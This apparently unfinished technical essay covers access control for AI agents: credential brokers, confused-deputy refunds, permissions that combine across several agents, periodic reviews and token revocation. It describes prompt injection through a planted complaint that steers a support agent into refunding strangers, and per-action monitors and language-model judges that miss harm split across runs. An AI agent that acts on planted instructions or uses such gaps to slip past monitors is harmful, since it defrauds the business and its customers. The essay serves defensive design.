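Across 2,000 random scenarios in a synthetic environment, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions with a forwarded bearer token, but a mean of 1.5 with the broker. Both numbers follow from the set-up. The first is the number of actions in the environment, and the second is the average task size, because the broker limits a sub-agent to its task. Dantuluri and Sundi say their main point is that reach with the broker stays the same as the environment grows, not the size of the reduction. I agree, but any correct subset check would give that result.

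A decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and an exchange took about 5.4. These figures probably exclude network trips and disk writes. With them, the delay should be in milliseconds, as it was for the brokers measured earlier. That is still short compared with the time a model takes to answer.

None of these tests used a live model, and outsiders can't repeat them because the code isn't public. The paper is good evidence that the requirements work together in one small program, but it doesn't measure how often real agents would need something the narrowed token blocks.

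### A wrong refund inside a permitted task

The claim that the broker blocks the confused deputy is too broad, because a broker that checks only authority can't detect when a permitted action is done for the wrong person. The test case presumably involved an action the narrowed token didn't allow.

Suppose the customer persuades the support agent to refund $40 on order 5120, which belongs to a stranger. The support agent's token covers any order, so the broker issues a narrower one for order 5120, and the payments agent pays. Authority narrowed at every step and the log is complete, but the customer had no right to request the refund. To prevent this, the broker must also check during the exchange that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

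Splitting the work between two agents helps a little. If the payments agent receives only an order number and an amount, and never the customer's message, the customer can't plant instructions in what it reads. It will still pay an incorrect refund if the request is correctly formatted.

This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a case among competing agents in which a monitor that checked delegations missed harm done through an authorized action. The case doesn't show how common such failures are.

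### Narrow grants that add up

Narrowing each grant can also leave a dangerous combination spread over several agents. Suppose one of the shop's agents may read customers' addresses and write notes on support tickets. Another may read the notes and send email to anyone. Call their grants A and B, and let F be the combination that the shop wants to forbid, reading addresses and emailing outsiders:

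F ⊄ A and F ⊄ B, but F ⊆ A ∪ B

One agent can copy an address into a note, and a second can email the note to a stranger, without either exceeding its grant. Zhou's certificates prevent two agents from combining their credentials to open a resource closed to both, by judging each agent separately. That check would not catch this case, because each agent uses only what it is allowed to use.

Pandey and Jain (2026) study this failure formally in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. According to the summary in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, they prove that some violations lie in the relation between two runs, neither of which is at fault alone, and that no monitor that sees one run at a time can catch these violations without false alarms. For example, copying an address into a note is harmless if only the delivery team reads the note, and emailing a note is harmless if it contains no address. A monitor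 that sees each action separately and never blocks harmless work has to allow both, so it also allows an address to be copied into a note that is then emailed.

Pandey and Jain also tested nine language models as judges. When the models saw one action at a time, they approved almost all the harmful examples, blocking them about as rarely as harmless ones. The same models flagged the problem when they saw the two runs together. But the researchers had constructed the examples, so they already knew which runs to pair. Without that knowledge, a shop whose agents complete 1,000 runs a day would have 499,500 possible pairs to check.

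#### Analysing the grants together

One way to reduce the search is to examine the grants before the agents run. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if they can message each other. The arrow stays only if the two agents' permissions lie far enough apart in the company's structure, as measured against a threshold that the company chooses. The method then looks for three patterns:

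- An agent can approve access for another agent that it also influences.
- An agent can influence whoever approves its access.
- Linked agents can together reach two areas that the company wants to keep apart.

The third pattern describes the address leak, but Parisel's definitions can miss it. For a link through a shared record, the distance depends only on what the first agent writes and what the second reads. If ticket notes are all that the first agent writes and all that the second reads, the distance is zero, and any positive threshold removes the arrow. If the two agents can also message each other, the distance takes all their permissions into account and might catch the leak. The only demonstration uses an invented company with ten agents, so there is no evidence yet of how many real problems the method would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

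*AuthorityLens* (2026) has the same aim and identifies minimal groups of agents that can together produce an outcome. *AgentCap* (2026) lets a company declare permissions mutually exclusive and includes a tool to find policies that interact badly before deployment. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded against it on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, but neither benchmark was designed to test grants that add up across agents. *AgentCap* also blocked every unauthorized action in its own multi-agent scenarios. This result is more relevant, but it comes from a controlled set-up that *AgentCap*'s designers chose.

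#### Checking what the agents produce

The other approach is to review the combined result while the agents work. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowReview, which checks what agents have combined before the system commits it. In controlled experiments, FlowReview cut the share of prohibited combinations that went through from 86.0% to zero without losing any authorized results. This is the most direct evidence that joint review can work, although a live business would have less clear rules about which combinations to prohibit.

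Zhang and colleagues count a defence as successful only if it blocks the prohibited use and completes the authorized one. That is a sensible test for the shop, because a flat ban on combining addresses with outside email would pass a test that counted only leaks, but would stop the shop from telling its courier where to deliver a new lamp. If the courier is the only outsider who needs addresses by email, the shop can let the second agent email only the courier, so that a note containing an address can't reach a stranger.

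## Periodic review of grants

The rule that one agent may email only the courier is right for as long as the shop uses that courier. If the shop changes firms, the old courier's address stays in the grant without causing an error. An access review, in which somebody checks that a grant still has an owner, a use and the right scope, should catch this.

### One review of the support agent

Suppose the shop reviews its support agent on 1 June. This agent replaced an older one in March and took over a copy of its grant, including the $300 refund limit left from the heater recall. The review has six steps:

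1. List every grant. The broker's own list is the place to start, but the shop also needs the payment service's list of live keys and a list of the agents that are actually running.
2. Confirm the owner and purpose. A named person has to explain what each permission is for now, not what it was for when somebody added it.
3. Compare the permissions the agent holds with those it has used, including the amounts and recipients.
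4. Decide whether to keep, narrow or remove each one.
5. Carry out the decision, at the broker and at any service that keeps its own copy of the permission.
6. Verify the result. In a test, the agent asks for a $101 refund and the broker should refuse it.

| Permission | Purpose on record | Use in the last 90 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read any order | Answering customers | 2,140 lookups | Narrow to the logged-in customer's orders |
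| Refund up to $300 | Heater recall in December | 212 refunds, the largest $96 | Narrow to $100 |
| Email any address | Confirming refunds | 212 emails, all to the customer on the order | Narrow to that customer's address |
| Cancel a duplicate charge | Correcting double payments | None | Keep, but require human approval |
| Export all orders | Last year's move to new software | None | Remove |
| The old support agent's whole grant | None, since the agent is gone | 3 requests | Remove and investigate |

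A tool that sorts permissions into used and unused would keep the $300 limit, because the agent issued 212 refunds under it. The reviewer has to look at the refund amounts to see that the limit is too high. The tool would also count the old agent's grant as used because of its three recent requests, even though no program should still be able to present that agent's identity.

The first step is hard because agents often act through accounts that no list connects to them. Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026) gives an example from Roy Katmor, chief executive of the identity security vendor Orchid. An onboarding agent connects to the personnel system, the login system, ticketing, payroll and some internal applications. Each connection may use an OAuth token, an API key, a service account or an account borrowed from a person. Katmor would record five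 things for each agent: its owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, the credentials it uses, the combined authority these give it, and what it does when it runs. Recording the combined authority can reveal a dangerous combination that reviewing each grant separately misses.

### What the written requirements demand

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes two controls that deal with review. AC-2, on managing accounts, requires organisations to review accounts "for compliance with account management requirements". AC-6(7), an addition to the control on least privilege, requires organisations to review the accounts' privileges "to validate the need for such privileges", and to reassign or remove privileges where necessary.

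The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that handle card data, has separate rules for reviewing people's and programs' access. A business must check that user accounts "remain appropriate based on job function" (requirement 7.2.4, in the copy on the compliance site myctrl.tools). It must also check that a program's access "remains appropriate for the function being performed" (requirement 7.2.5.1, according to Cloudaware's *7.2.5.1 All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges*). Both rules require the business to address any inappropriate access and management to acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate.

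| Requirement | What it covers | How often |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-2 | Accounts, including service accounts | The organisation decides |
| NIST AC-6(7) | Privileges of the roles or classes of users that the organisation names | The organisation decides |
| PCI DSS 7.2.4 | User accounts, including those of suppliers | At least every six months |
| PCI DSS 7.2.5.1 | Application and system accounts | The business decides, through a formal risk analysis |

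The NIST wording dates from 2020 and is still in force, because NIST's August 2025 release did not change either control. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, from the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, sets values for several other access controls but no review interval for these two. The compliance guide WithPCI suggests six months for application accounts as well, which is reasonable, though the standard does not require it.

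None of the four requirements mentions AI agents, though all can apply to them. NIST's control on least privilege covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes the support agent well. But AC-6(7) applies only to the classes of user that the organisation lists, so a company that lists administrators and omits agents can comply without reviewing any agents. AC-2 deals with accounts, but an agent behind a broker may have one account and a grant with fifty permissions, so a reviewer could correctly confirm that the account is still in use without looking at the grant.

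PCI DSS covers the shop's agent only if the agent can affect systems that hold card data. An agent that sends an order number to an outside payment service may never handle a card number. If the standard does apply, its separate treatment of people and programs creates a loophole for agents that use a person's account. Every six months, reviewers check whether the access on an accountant's login suits the accountant's job. It probably does, even if an agent that only needs to read invoices has been using the same login.

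### Guidance from 2026

On 1 May, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from agencies in five countries. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), includes a hypothetical case in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions "only at initial deployment". Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the purchasing agent, inherits the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

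The agencies recommend that organisations keep a trusted register of agents, periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key not on it. They also recommend logging changes in privilege and auditing them regularly for drift but, like NIST, don't define "regularly".

In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) opened a public consultation that asked, among other things, how organisations authorise and audit agents. The project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the replies and invites further comments. NIST is still gathering views, so a company that wants a review interval for its agents in 2026 has to choose one itself.

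### Removing what the agent hasn't used

The simplest rule for the fourth step is to remove every permission that the agent hasn't used lately. Let G be the grant and N the permissions the work needs, as before, and let U be those the agent used during some window of time. Trimming by use replaces G with G ∩ U, and it can go wrong in two ways:

wrongly removed = (G ∩ N) \ U

wrongly kept = (G ∩ U) \ N

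The size of the first error depends on how rarely the agent needs a permission. If the need arises at random, once every *m* days on average, the chance that a window of *W* days contains no use at all is

P(no use) = e^(−W/m)

| How often the need arises | 30-day window | 90-day window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 37% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| Quarterly | 72% | 37% | 2% |
| Yearly | 92% | 78% | 37% |
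| Every five years | 98% | 95% | 82% |

A 90-day window works well for a permission needed monthly, but it gives the wrong result 78% of the time for one needed yearly. Reducing that error to 5% requires a window about three times the interval between uses, or three years. The shop would then also keep every permission it no longer needs for three years.

These errors add up across a grant. Suppose an agent has 100 permissions that it uses less than once a quarter, of which 80 are obsolete and 20 meet a yearly need. After 90 days, all 80 obsolete permissions and about 16 of the others will look unused. Removing all 96 would be right in five cases out of six, but the shop would discover the 16 mistakes one at a time over the following year, each while a customer was waiting.

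Many needs aren't random either. The shop's agent handles holiday returns every January, so a 90-day window that ends in September will miss them every year. The formula also assumes that the agent had the permission for the whole window. If the shop granted it last week, it has had little chance to appear in the log.

Control AC-2 in NIST's catalogue advises organisations not to confuse temporary accounts with infrequently used ones, such as a local login for when the network is down. The infrequently used accounts should "remain available" and have no automatic removal date. But another part of AC-2 calls for disabling accounts after a period of inactivity. To follow both, an organisation has to mark its rarely used accounts in advance so that an automatic rule doesn't disable them along with forgotten ones.

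With a broker, the shop can move an unused permission from the automatic tier to the one that requires human approval, as in the table for the duplicate charge, rather than keep it unchanged or remove it. Somebody then at least sees the request if an attacker tries to use the permission, and a real need requires only one decision a year from the support manager.

#### When past use is misuse

The second error is more dangerous, because trimming by use assumes the agent needed every permission it used. Suppose an attacker has been steering the support agent into looking up strangers' addresses once a week since March. By June the log contains a dozen successful lookups, and if the review uses a tool that builds the new grant from the log, it will renew the permission the attacker is exploiting.

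In the joint guidance's example of a purchasing agent, the attacker acts through a trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate. Even without an attacker, the logs may include cases where the agent used a powerful tool when an ordinary one would have been enough.

Reviewers therefore need evidence from a source other than the agent to judge whether it needs a permission. For the dozen address lookups, they could check whether the customer had an open ticket each time. A usage log is useful for choosing which permissions to question, but it isn't enough to establish whether the agent needs them.

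### How long an unneeded permission survives

Suppose the shop holds a review every *I* days, and each review catches a given unneeded permission with probability *p*. The need for a permission usually ends somewhere between two reviews, so the next review is *I*/2 days away on average. It takes 1/*p* reviews on average to catch the permission, and every review after the first adds another *I* days:

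average survival = I/2 + I(1/p − 1) = I(1/p − 1/2)

| Review interval | Catches everything (p = 1) | Catches half (p = 1/2) | Catches a quarter (p = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days | 105 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 135 days | 315 days |
| 182 days | 91 days | 273 days | 637 days |

A monthly review that catches half of the unneeded permissions works as well as a quarterly review that catches all of them. But if more frequent reviews make people careless, some of the gain disappears. An organization that moves from quarterly to monthly reviews gets no benefit if the share of unneeded permissions caught in each review falls from one half to one fifth.

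The average time an unneeded permission stays in place also determines how much excess access exists at any moment. If 20 permissions a year become unneeded and each remains for an average of 135 days, the shop has about seven of them at any time. With perfect quarterly reviews, it would have two or three.

The formula underestimates how long unneeded permissions last because it assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch each one at every review. A reviewer who didn't understand an obscure permission in March probably won't understand it in June. Suppose half of the unneeded permissions are obvious and reviewers always catch them, but the other half are obscure and reviewers catch them only one time in ten. Using the average catch rate of 55%, the formula gives an average lifetime of 119 days under quarterly reviews. The actual average is 450 days, because the obscure permissions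 last 855 days on average.

It makes sense, then, to spend more effort reviewing some permissions than others. The shop could review refund and email permissions monthly and access to public product descriptions yearly. PCI DSS allows this for programs because the business sets the review interval based on its own risk analysis.

### Reviewers who keep everything

The value of *p* depends on whether reviewers examine the grants. A manager with a list of 400 permissions and a button that keeps them all has an incentive to press it. If the manager removes a permission someone needs, a complaint follows the same week, but no one may ever notice an unneeded permission that was kept.

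The measurements of careless approval described earlier cover single prompts, so they don't give a value of *p* for reviews. If reviewers caught an unneeded permission 13.6% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, the permission would survive quarterly reviews for 617 days on average. Reviewers may do better because no task is waiting for their answer, or worse because an unneeded permission looks much less alarming than a dangerous command.

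WithPCI lists missed reviews and a lack of evidence that a review took place as two common pitfalls. A manager who keeps all 400 permissions and signs the form avoids both, even without reading the list. An auditor who wants to know whether the manager read it would have to examine the decisions, and even a long run of "keep" decisions could be correct if somebody had cleaned up the list the quarter before.

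The shop can measure *p* directly by planting a few decoys before each review. A decoy is a grant with an invented purpose, written for an agent identity that no program can obtain, so it is harmless if reviewers miss it. If reviewers remove three of five decoys, the estimate of *p* is 60%. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the shop would have to combine the results of several reviews to get a reliable estimate.

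The wording of the question may matter too. AC-6(7) requires corrective action if the organisation can't revalidate the need for a privilege, so whoever wants to keep the privilege has to justify it. A form that follows this rule would leave the decision blank and ask the owner to name the task that would fail without the permission. Answering would take longer than ticking a box, which is another reason to keep the list short.

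NIST's control on separating duties recommends that the people who administer access don't also run the audit. In the shop, the developer who wrote the grant could explain it, but the support manager should decide whether to keep it. The agent should have no part in the decision, since the joint guidance forbids agents from changing their own privileges. A model could still compare the permissions the agent holds with those it has used, as long as that model isn't the agent under review.

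### Calendars, events and end dates

A review can also start because something has happened, or the grant can carry an end date and lapse unless somebody renews it.

| | Scheduled review | Review after an event | Lapse unless renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The calendar | The owner leaves, the model or tools change, or the agent falls idle | An end date in the grant |
| Best at catching | Needs that faded gradually | Sudden changes | Grants that nobody owns |
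| What it misses | Changes soon after a review | Changes that nobody reports | Grants that owners renew from habit |
| If nobody acts | The grant stays | The grant stays | The grant ends |

NIST's AC-2 already requires the organisation to tell account managers when an account is no longer required, when a user leaves or moves, and when an individual's need for access changes. For an agent, the organisation also has to treat a new model or tool as a trigger for review, because a new model may use the same permissions differently and a new tool may complete a dangerous combination of permissions. The joint guidance also recommends reducing the agent's access after failures or unexpected behaviour.

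A review triggered by events would have caught the $300 limit late. The returns dwindled during January and stopped in February, but nobody resigned, no software changed, and the agent kept making refunds every day. The first event came in March, when the shop replaced the agent. A review then could have stopped the new agent from taking over the old limit. A scheduled review would also have caught the limit eventually. An end date would have been better than either, because the person who raised the limit in December knew the recall was temporary and could have set the limit to return to $100 on 1 March.

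NIST takes this approach to temporary and emergency accounts, which should end after a set time "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". The same reasoning applies to a temporary increase in what a permanent account may do, such as the one the heater recall led to, although NIST's rule doesn't cover that case.

End dates don't prevent careless approval. An owner who renews every grant has the same *p* as a reviewer who keeps every grant, and average survival follows the same formula, with the length of the grant in place of the review interval. End dates help when the owner has gone. In that case *p* is one, because the grant lapses if nobody answers, whereas *p* is zero under a scheduled review that keeps unanswered grants.

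End dates can also make useful grants lapse. If the refund grant ends on a public holiday while its owner is away, customers wait for their refunds. The shop can reduce this risk by sending a warning two weeks ahead, naming a second person who can renew the grant, and avoiding end dates in its busiest season. It could also let the agent keep using a lapsed permission with human approval for a month before removing it. Rarely used access of last resort, such as the login for when the network is down, should have no automatic end date, in line with NIST's advice.

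*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* adds a kind of review to its expiring permission extensions. If an agent keeps borrowing the same permission for legitimate work, the system prompts the owner to consider adding it to the agent's baseline. A manipulated agent can also produce this pattern, so the owner would still have to check what the access was for. The baseline doesn't expire with the extensions, so it needs its own review. The paper observes that organisations review the permissions underneath an agent "periodically, if at all".

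### Reviews in current products

Identity products each cover part of this work, and a company can easily assume that one covers what another leaves out. Microsoft's guide to meeting PCI DSS with Entra describes access packages, which bundle permissions so that a company can approve them and periodically review them. These packages suit step two of the review, but if the $300 limit exists only in the shop's broker, reviewing them won't cover it.

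1Password announced a credential broker in June 2026. According to the training organisation NHI Mgmt Group, a version in private testing checks the identity of a particular GitHub workflow before it releases a credential. 1Password relies on another product, Apono, to control what the credential can do in the target system. A reviewer would have to check the broker to see who can request a credential and Apono to see what that credential allows.

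Orchid's approach is closest to step three, because Katmor recommends comparing the agent's observed behaviour with the purpose the company approved. A mismatch could lead to tighter controls or a switch that stops only that agent. The Help Net Security account is a short summary of a vendor's video, with no figures on how many mismatches turn out to be real.

For many agents, no product starts a review. Apelblat of Token Security told Help Net Security that people decide a chatbot's access implicitly when they create it, outside the normal review process. He would have somebody record, whenever an agent is created, which identity it uses, what that identity can do, and how to withdraw it. A reviewer needs these facts six months later and usually can't reconstruct them.

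### Whether short-lived credentials make review unnecessary

Some broker designers think periodic review is the wrong remedy. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, argues that an agent may take a different route each time it does the same task, so nobody can choose the right permissions in advance. Organisations either grant too much or track the permissions agents accumulate, which Artis calls "a cleanup operation dressed as a strategy". The alternative is a broker that issues each credential for one task, by default for five minutes. The agent can renew the credential a limited number of times but cannot widen its scope.

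Artis has a point that past use is a poor guide to an agent's future needs if its route varies from run to run. Reviewers who remove unused permissions will then remove more needed ones by mistake. Short-lived credentials also leave reviewers with less to check, because nobody has to find the owner of a token that expired minutes after its task ended.

To show the danger of longer-lived tokens, Artis imagines 100 agents that finish each task in two minutes but hold their tokens for 15. If each agent runs 1,000 cycles a day, the tokens remain valid for a combined 21,666 hours after the work is done. But an agent can fit at most 720 two-minute cycles into a day, which lowers the total to 15,600 hours. That is still a lot of needless exposure, and a broker removes it.

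However, the calculation counts tokens but not the grant. Artis's broker compares each request with a permission ceiling, which is the most access the application may ever hand out. The ceiling remains between tasks, so it is standing access, like any other grant. If the shop's ceiling still permits $300 refunds in June, shortening the tokens' lifetime from five minutes to one will not lower that limit.

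NHI Mgmt Group, which also favours brokers, draws a more moderate conclusion. It argues that traditional reviews depend on credentials lasting long enough to be reviewed, which brokered credentials don't. Reviewers therefore have to examine the rules for issuing credentials and the logs of their delivery instead. Every connection still needs an owner, a defined scope, a way to reauthorise it and a documented way to revoke it. This is a better account of what a broker changes, although the organisation sells courses on the subject and offers no measurements.

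How much review remains depends on the ceiling. The support agent's ceiling is only a few lines long, and the support manager could check it against the broker's log in ten minutes. A coding agent's ceiling covers all 48 repositories it may need, because nobody knows which one will break next. Even if its credentials are as short-lived and narrow as Artis proposes, somebody will still have to ask every few months whether the agent should be able to request write access to the payroll code.

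## Revoking access and stopping work already under way

A review can take a week without much harm, but some access has to end at once. Suppose the shop's developer notices that the support agent is refunding strangers' orders because somebody planted an instruction in a complaint. The developer revokes the agent's current refund token, which had less than a minute left anyway. The agent immediately asks the broker for another, and the broker issues one because the grant still allows refunds.

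### What the shop can revoke

The developer can withdraw the token, the grant, the agent's identity, or everything that derives from the decision to let the agent issue refunds.

| What the shop withdraws | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The refund token | Calls made with that token | The agent gets another token under the same grant |
| The grant | New tokens for refunds | Tokens already issued, until they expire |
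| The agent's identity | New requests to the broker in the agent's name | Tokens already issued, and the grant, which another program could use if it obtained the same identity |
| Everything derived from the original authorization | Tokens, delegated tokens, queued jobs and reservations | Work that has separate authorization |

It's safer for the developer to withdraw the grant first and then cancel the tokens issued under it, including any that the payments agent holds. If the developer cancels the tokens first, the agent can collect a new one while the grant is still in place.

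South distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and everything attached to it. An agent that has only lost its session may still have its registration, which an attacker could use later. South proposes that a company's central login system delete the identity and notify every connected organisation. Those organisations would remove the agent from their access lists, and someone would transfer or shut down anything the agent owned. This process should remove grants like the one that outlived the shop's old support agent.

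After a break-in, the shop also has to look for access that the intruder created. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* recommends checking the logs for new keys, accounts and role assignments after replacing a leaked credential. The intruder in the Entra case took five minutes to get from search to theft, and an intruder that fast has time to create several of these before anyone responds.

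### How a revocation reaches the service

Withdrawing the grant takes effect at the broker, but the payment service also needs a way to check whether an existing token is still valid.

| Method | How it works | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The service compares the token's end time with its clock | The rest of the token's lifetime | More requests for new tokens |
| Token revocation (RFC 7009) | A program asks the issuer to cancel a named token | Until the service gets the update | One request, plus a way to update each service |
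| Check on every use | The service asks the issuer whether the token is still valid | Almost none | A network trip for each call, and dependence on the issuer |
| Security events | The issuer sends services a signed notice, or they collect it | Short if delivery works, unlimited if it fails | Receivers, retries and confirmation of delivery |

OAuth's revocation standard, RFC 7009, lets a client cancel an access or refresh token at the server that issued it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) points out that the standard allows for some servers receiving the cancellation later than others. If a payment service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it never contacts the issuer, so it will keep accepting the cancelled token until it expires.

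Subramanian and Sengupta argue that if a service can validate a token entirely offline, revoking that token is extremely hard or even impossible, while an online check delays every transaction. They consider the delay acceptable in most cases. Tokens that agents can narrow offline, such as macaroons, are even harder to revoke. South finds no clear way to send a revocation promptly down a chain of tokens that agents have already passed on.

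The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a protocol for sending security events between organisations. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines particular events, such as the end of a session. The sender can push events to the receiver, or the receiver can poll for them. Pushing is usually faster, but if no messages arrive, the receiver can't tell whether nobody has revoked anything or the connection is broken. With polling, the receiver can detect a broken connection because the poll fails.

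Liu and colleagues compared several methods of sending revocations to gateways, servers that check agents' calls to tools. They simulated 1,000 gateways and used models of each method rather than products. When 20% of deliveries were suppressed, a system that pushed events and had a separate repair route let through 0.9 calls per gateway after revocation, compared with 50.5 for polling a log. The push system used about eight messages per gateway and polling about six. With 50% suppressed, the push system let through 1.7 calls per gateway but needed 9.5 messages, more than the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance.

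A broker that makes the calls itself avoids most of this trouble, because it can refuse the next call as soon as its own rule changes. Hartman suggests this arrangement for services that handle revocation unreliably. The CB4A draft lets the credential delivery point cancel tokens held by agents as soon as monitoring detects something unusual, but states that some delay will always remain at services that cache earlier decisions. The draft also mentions three configurable revocation strategies without describing them, and lists mid-task revocation only at the most advanced of its three feature levels.

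### How many calls can still get through

Let *r* be the number of calls per second, *L* the token's remaining lifetime and *d* the time until the service starts refusing it, both in seconds. Then:

calls after revocation ≤ r × min(L, d)

The smaller of the two times counts because the token stops working when it expires or when the revocation arrives, whichever comes first. At two calls a second, with refunds of up to $100 each and no daily ceiling, the limits are:

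| What stops the token first | Time | Most calls | Most money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry after an hour | 3,600 seconds | 7,200 | $720,000 |
| Expiry after a minute | 60 seconds | 120 | $12,000 |
| Revocation | 5.2 seconds | About 10 | About $1,000 |

The bound assumes the shop has also withdrawn the grant. Otherwise the agent gets a new token and the count starts again. The rate *r* must include calls from everyone who uses the token. If a thief copies a bearer token to 50 machines and each makes two calls a second, *r* is 100.

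If a revocation never reaches the payment service, *d* has no limit and the token works until it expires. Short lifetimes are therefore worth having even with fast revocation. But a revocation system that takes five minutes adds nothing for tokens that last one minute.

### The Sovereign Execution Broker's test

The figure of 5.2 seconds comes from the *Sovereign Execution Broker* paper. Every certificate in that system contains a number called the revocation epoch. To revoke certificates, an administrator raises the number at a central service. The broker fetches the current number every five seconds, keeps a copy, and refuses any certificate with the old number.

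The researchers queued certificates, raised the number and measured how long the broker took to refuse all requests. The mean delay was 2.6 seconds and the maximum was 5.2. Almost all of the delay was time spent waiting for the next poll, which averages 2.5 seconds for a change made at a random moment and is at most five.

The shop could reduce the delay by checking every request with the central service. In the same tests, a check took 0.03 milliseconds against the local copy and 2.40 milliseconds against the central service. The extra time is small for a broker that already takes 28 milliseconds or more. The main objection is the load on the central service. A thousand brokers polling every five seconds send it 200 queries a second. If each broker handled ten actions a second, checking every action would send it 10,000 queries a second.

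If the broker loses contact with the revocation service, its copy of the revocation data expires after five seconds, and the broker then refuses every request until the connection returns. In 1,000 simulated cases, no request got through after the copy expired. An attacker who blocks a revocation therefore gains at most a few seconds of access. But anyone who can cut the connection can also stop every agent that depends on the broker.

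The measured delay ends when the broker refuses new requests, so it doesn't cover credentials already issued. These credentials last 60 seconds for Kubernetes and 900 seconds for AWS, the shortest lifetime AWS allows for them. At two calls a second, an AWS credential that leaks just before revocation allows up to 1,800 calls, not ten, although its narrow scope limits what those calls can do.

The epoch is also global, so raising it to stop the support agent cancels every other agent's pending certificates, and those agents have to apply again. This is reasonable during a company-wide emergency but clumsy when only one agent is misbehaving.

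### Jobs that outlive the agent

Suppose the manipulated support agent puts 40 refunds in a queue at 1:55, and a separate worker program pays whatever is in the queue at midnight. At 2:00 the shop withdraws the agent's grant, cancels its tokens and shuts it down, and each step reports success. The worker still pays all 40 refunds at midnight because it uses its own credential.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a preprint from September 2026, explains why the usual confirmations can't rule this out:

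| Confirmation | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledged a cancellation | It accepted the request or tried to carry it out | The underlying work finishes anyway |
| The agent's process has ended | One program has stopped | Jobs, timers and tokens that it left elsewhere continue |
| The issuer revoked the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Derived tokens still work, and operations already accepted go ahead |

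Cancellation in the Model Context Protocol is only a request, because by the time it arrives, the remote service may already have done something it can't undo.

The preprint defines a stricter goal, root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original authorization, such as the shop's decision to let the support agent issue refunds. Quiescence means that no new action can take effect under that root, and that there is a record of every outstanding action that a service accepted before it began refusing them. Reaching this state takes five steps:

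1. Retire the root. A central ledger records that it has ended, and from then on nobody can issue, pass on or widen access under it.
2. List everything that still depends on the root, including tokens, delegated tasks, queued jobs, timers and reservations.
3. Install a fence at every service that can carry out an action. The fence refuses any action that relies on the retired root, even if the agent scheduled it earlier.
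4. Account for jobs in transit. Each handover has a unique number and must end in acceptance, refusal or expiry. Without this step, two services could both report that they have nothing outstanding while a job is travelling between them.
5. Combine signed reports from all the services. The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or, if evidence is missing, "indeterminate". A timeout never counts as success.

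In the shop, the broker's check on the worker's payments could act as the fence. The broker would need to record which authorization each queued refund depends on, because the worker's own credential is still valid.

The midnight worker may also pay refunds for the accounts department. Shutting it down would stop those too, so the protocol lets a job continue if another current authorization is sufficient for the same operation. The ledger has to record the switch to that authorization, so that nobody can keep a job running just by relabelling it. If a refund needs both the support grant and the manager's approval, withdrawing either one stops it.

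The researchers tested a small implementation on 17 cases. In seven of them, a program had already scheduled an action, which then arrived late:

| What happened before the action arrived | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program acknowledged a cancellation | 2 | Accepted |
| The ledger retired the root, but there was no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| The ledger retired the root and the service had a fence | 2 | Refused |
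| The same, followed by a restart | 1 | Refused |
| The same, but the request came through a process with outdated records | 1 | Refused |

The other ten cases included a missing fence, a job in transit and work with a second authorization. All 17 ended as the researchers had specified in advance. A separately written checker accepted the 17 records and rejected 44 altered ones.

The comparison isolates the effect of the fence well, because the late action was the same each time. But the actions were harmless records on a local machine, and the comparison used no outside service or real credential. The mathematical guarantee also requires a complete list of services and a working fence at each one. If the payment service can't list or refuse its outstanding jobs, the result is "indeterminate", and the shop could get that result often.

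A fence also can't stop an action that has passed its last check. If the payment service itself had accepted the 40 refunds at 1:55 and was set to pay them without another check, the protocol would record them as already committed and the money would go out. The shop should therefore keep delayed jobs in its own queue and have the broker check the grant both when the agent schedules a job and when the job runs.

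### When only some gateways enforce the revocation

A large company may have many gateways, each with its own copy of an agent's permissions. Liu and colleagues, writing in October 2026, divide a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | A notice is waiting to go out |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the notice, or the sender's push has succeeded |
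| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun refusing the agent and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period |

They call this an outcome contract, because a revocation counts as complete only if it had the intended result:

complete = C0 and C4 and C5

The intermediate stages show progress but can't establish that revocation is complete. Two companies could have identical records up to C3, even if every gateway refuses the agent at one company while a gateway at the other never received the notice and lets a refund through. No method that reads only those records can tell the two companies apart.

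The Global Token Revocation proposal separates accepting a revocation request from completing it. A request is complete when the issuer has revoked the tokens and requires a new login, but some gateways may still accept the old tokens at that point.

#### A broken connection behind a successful delivery

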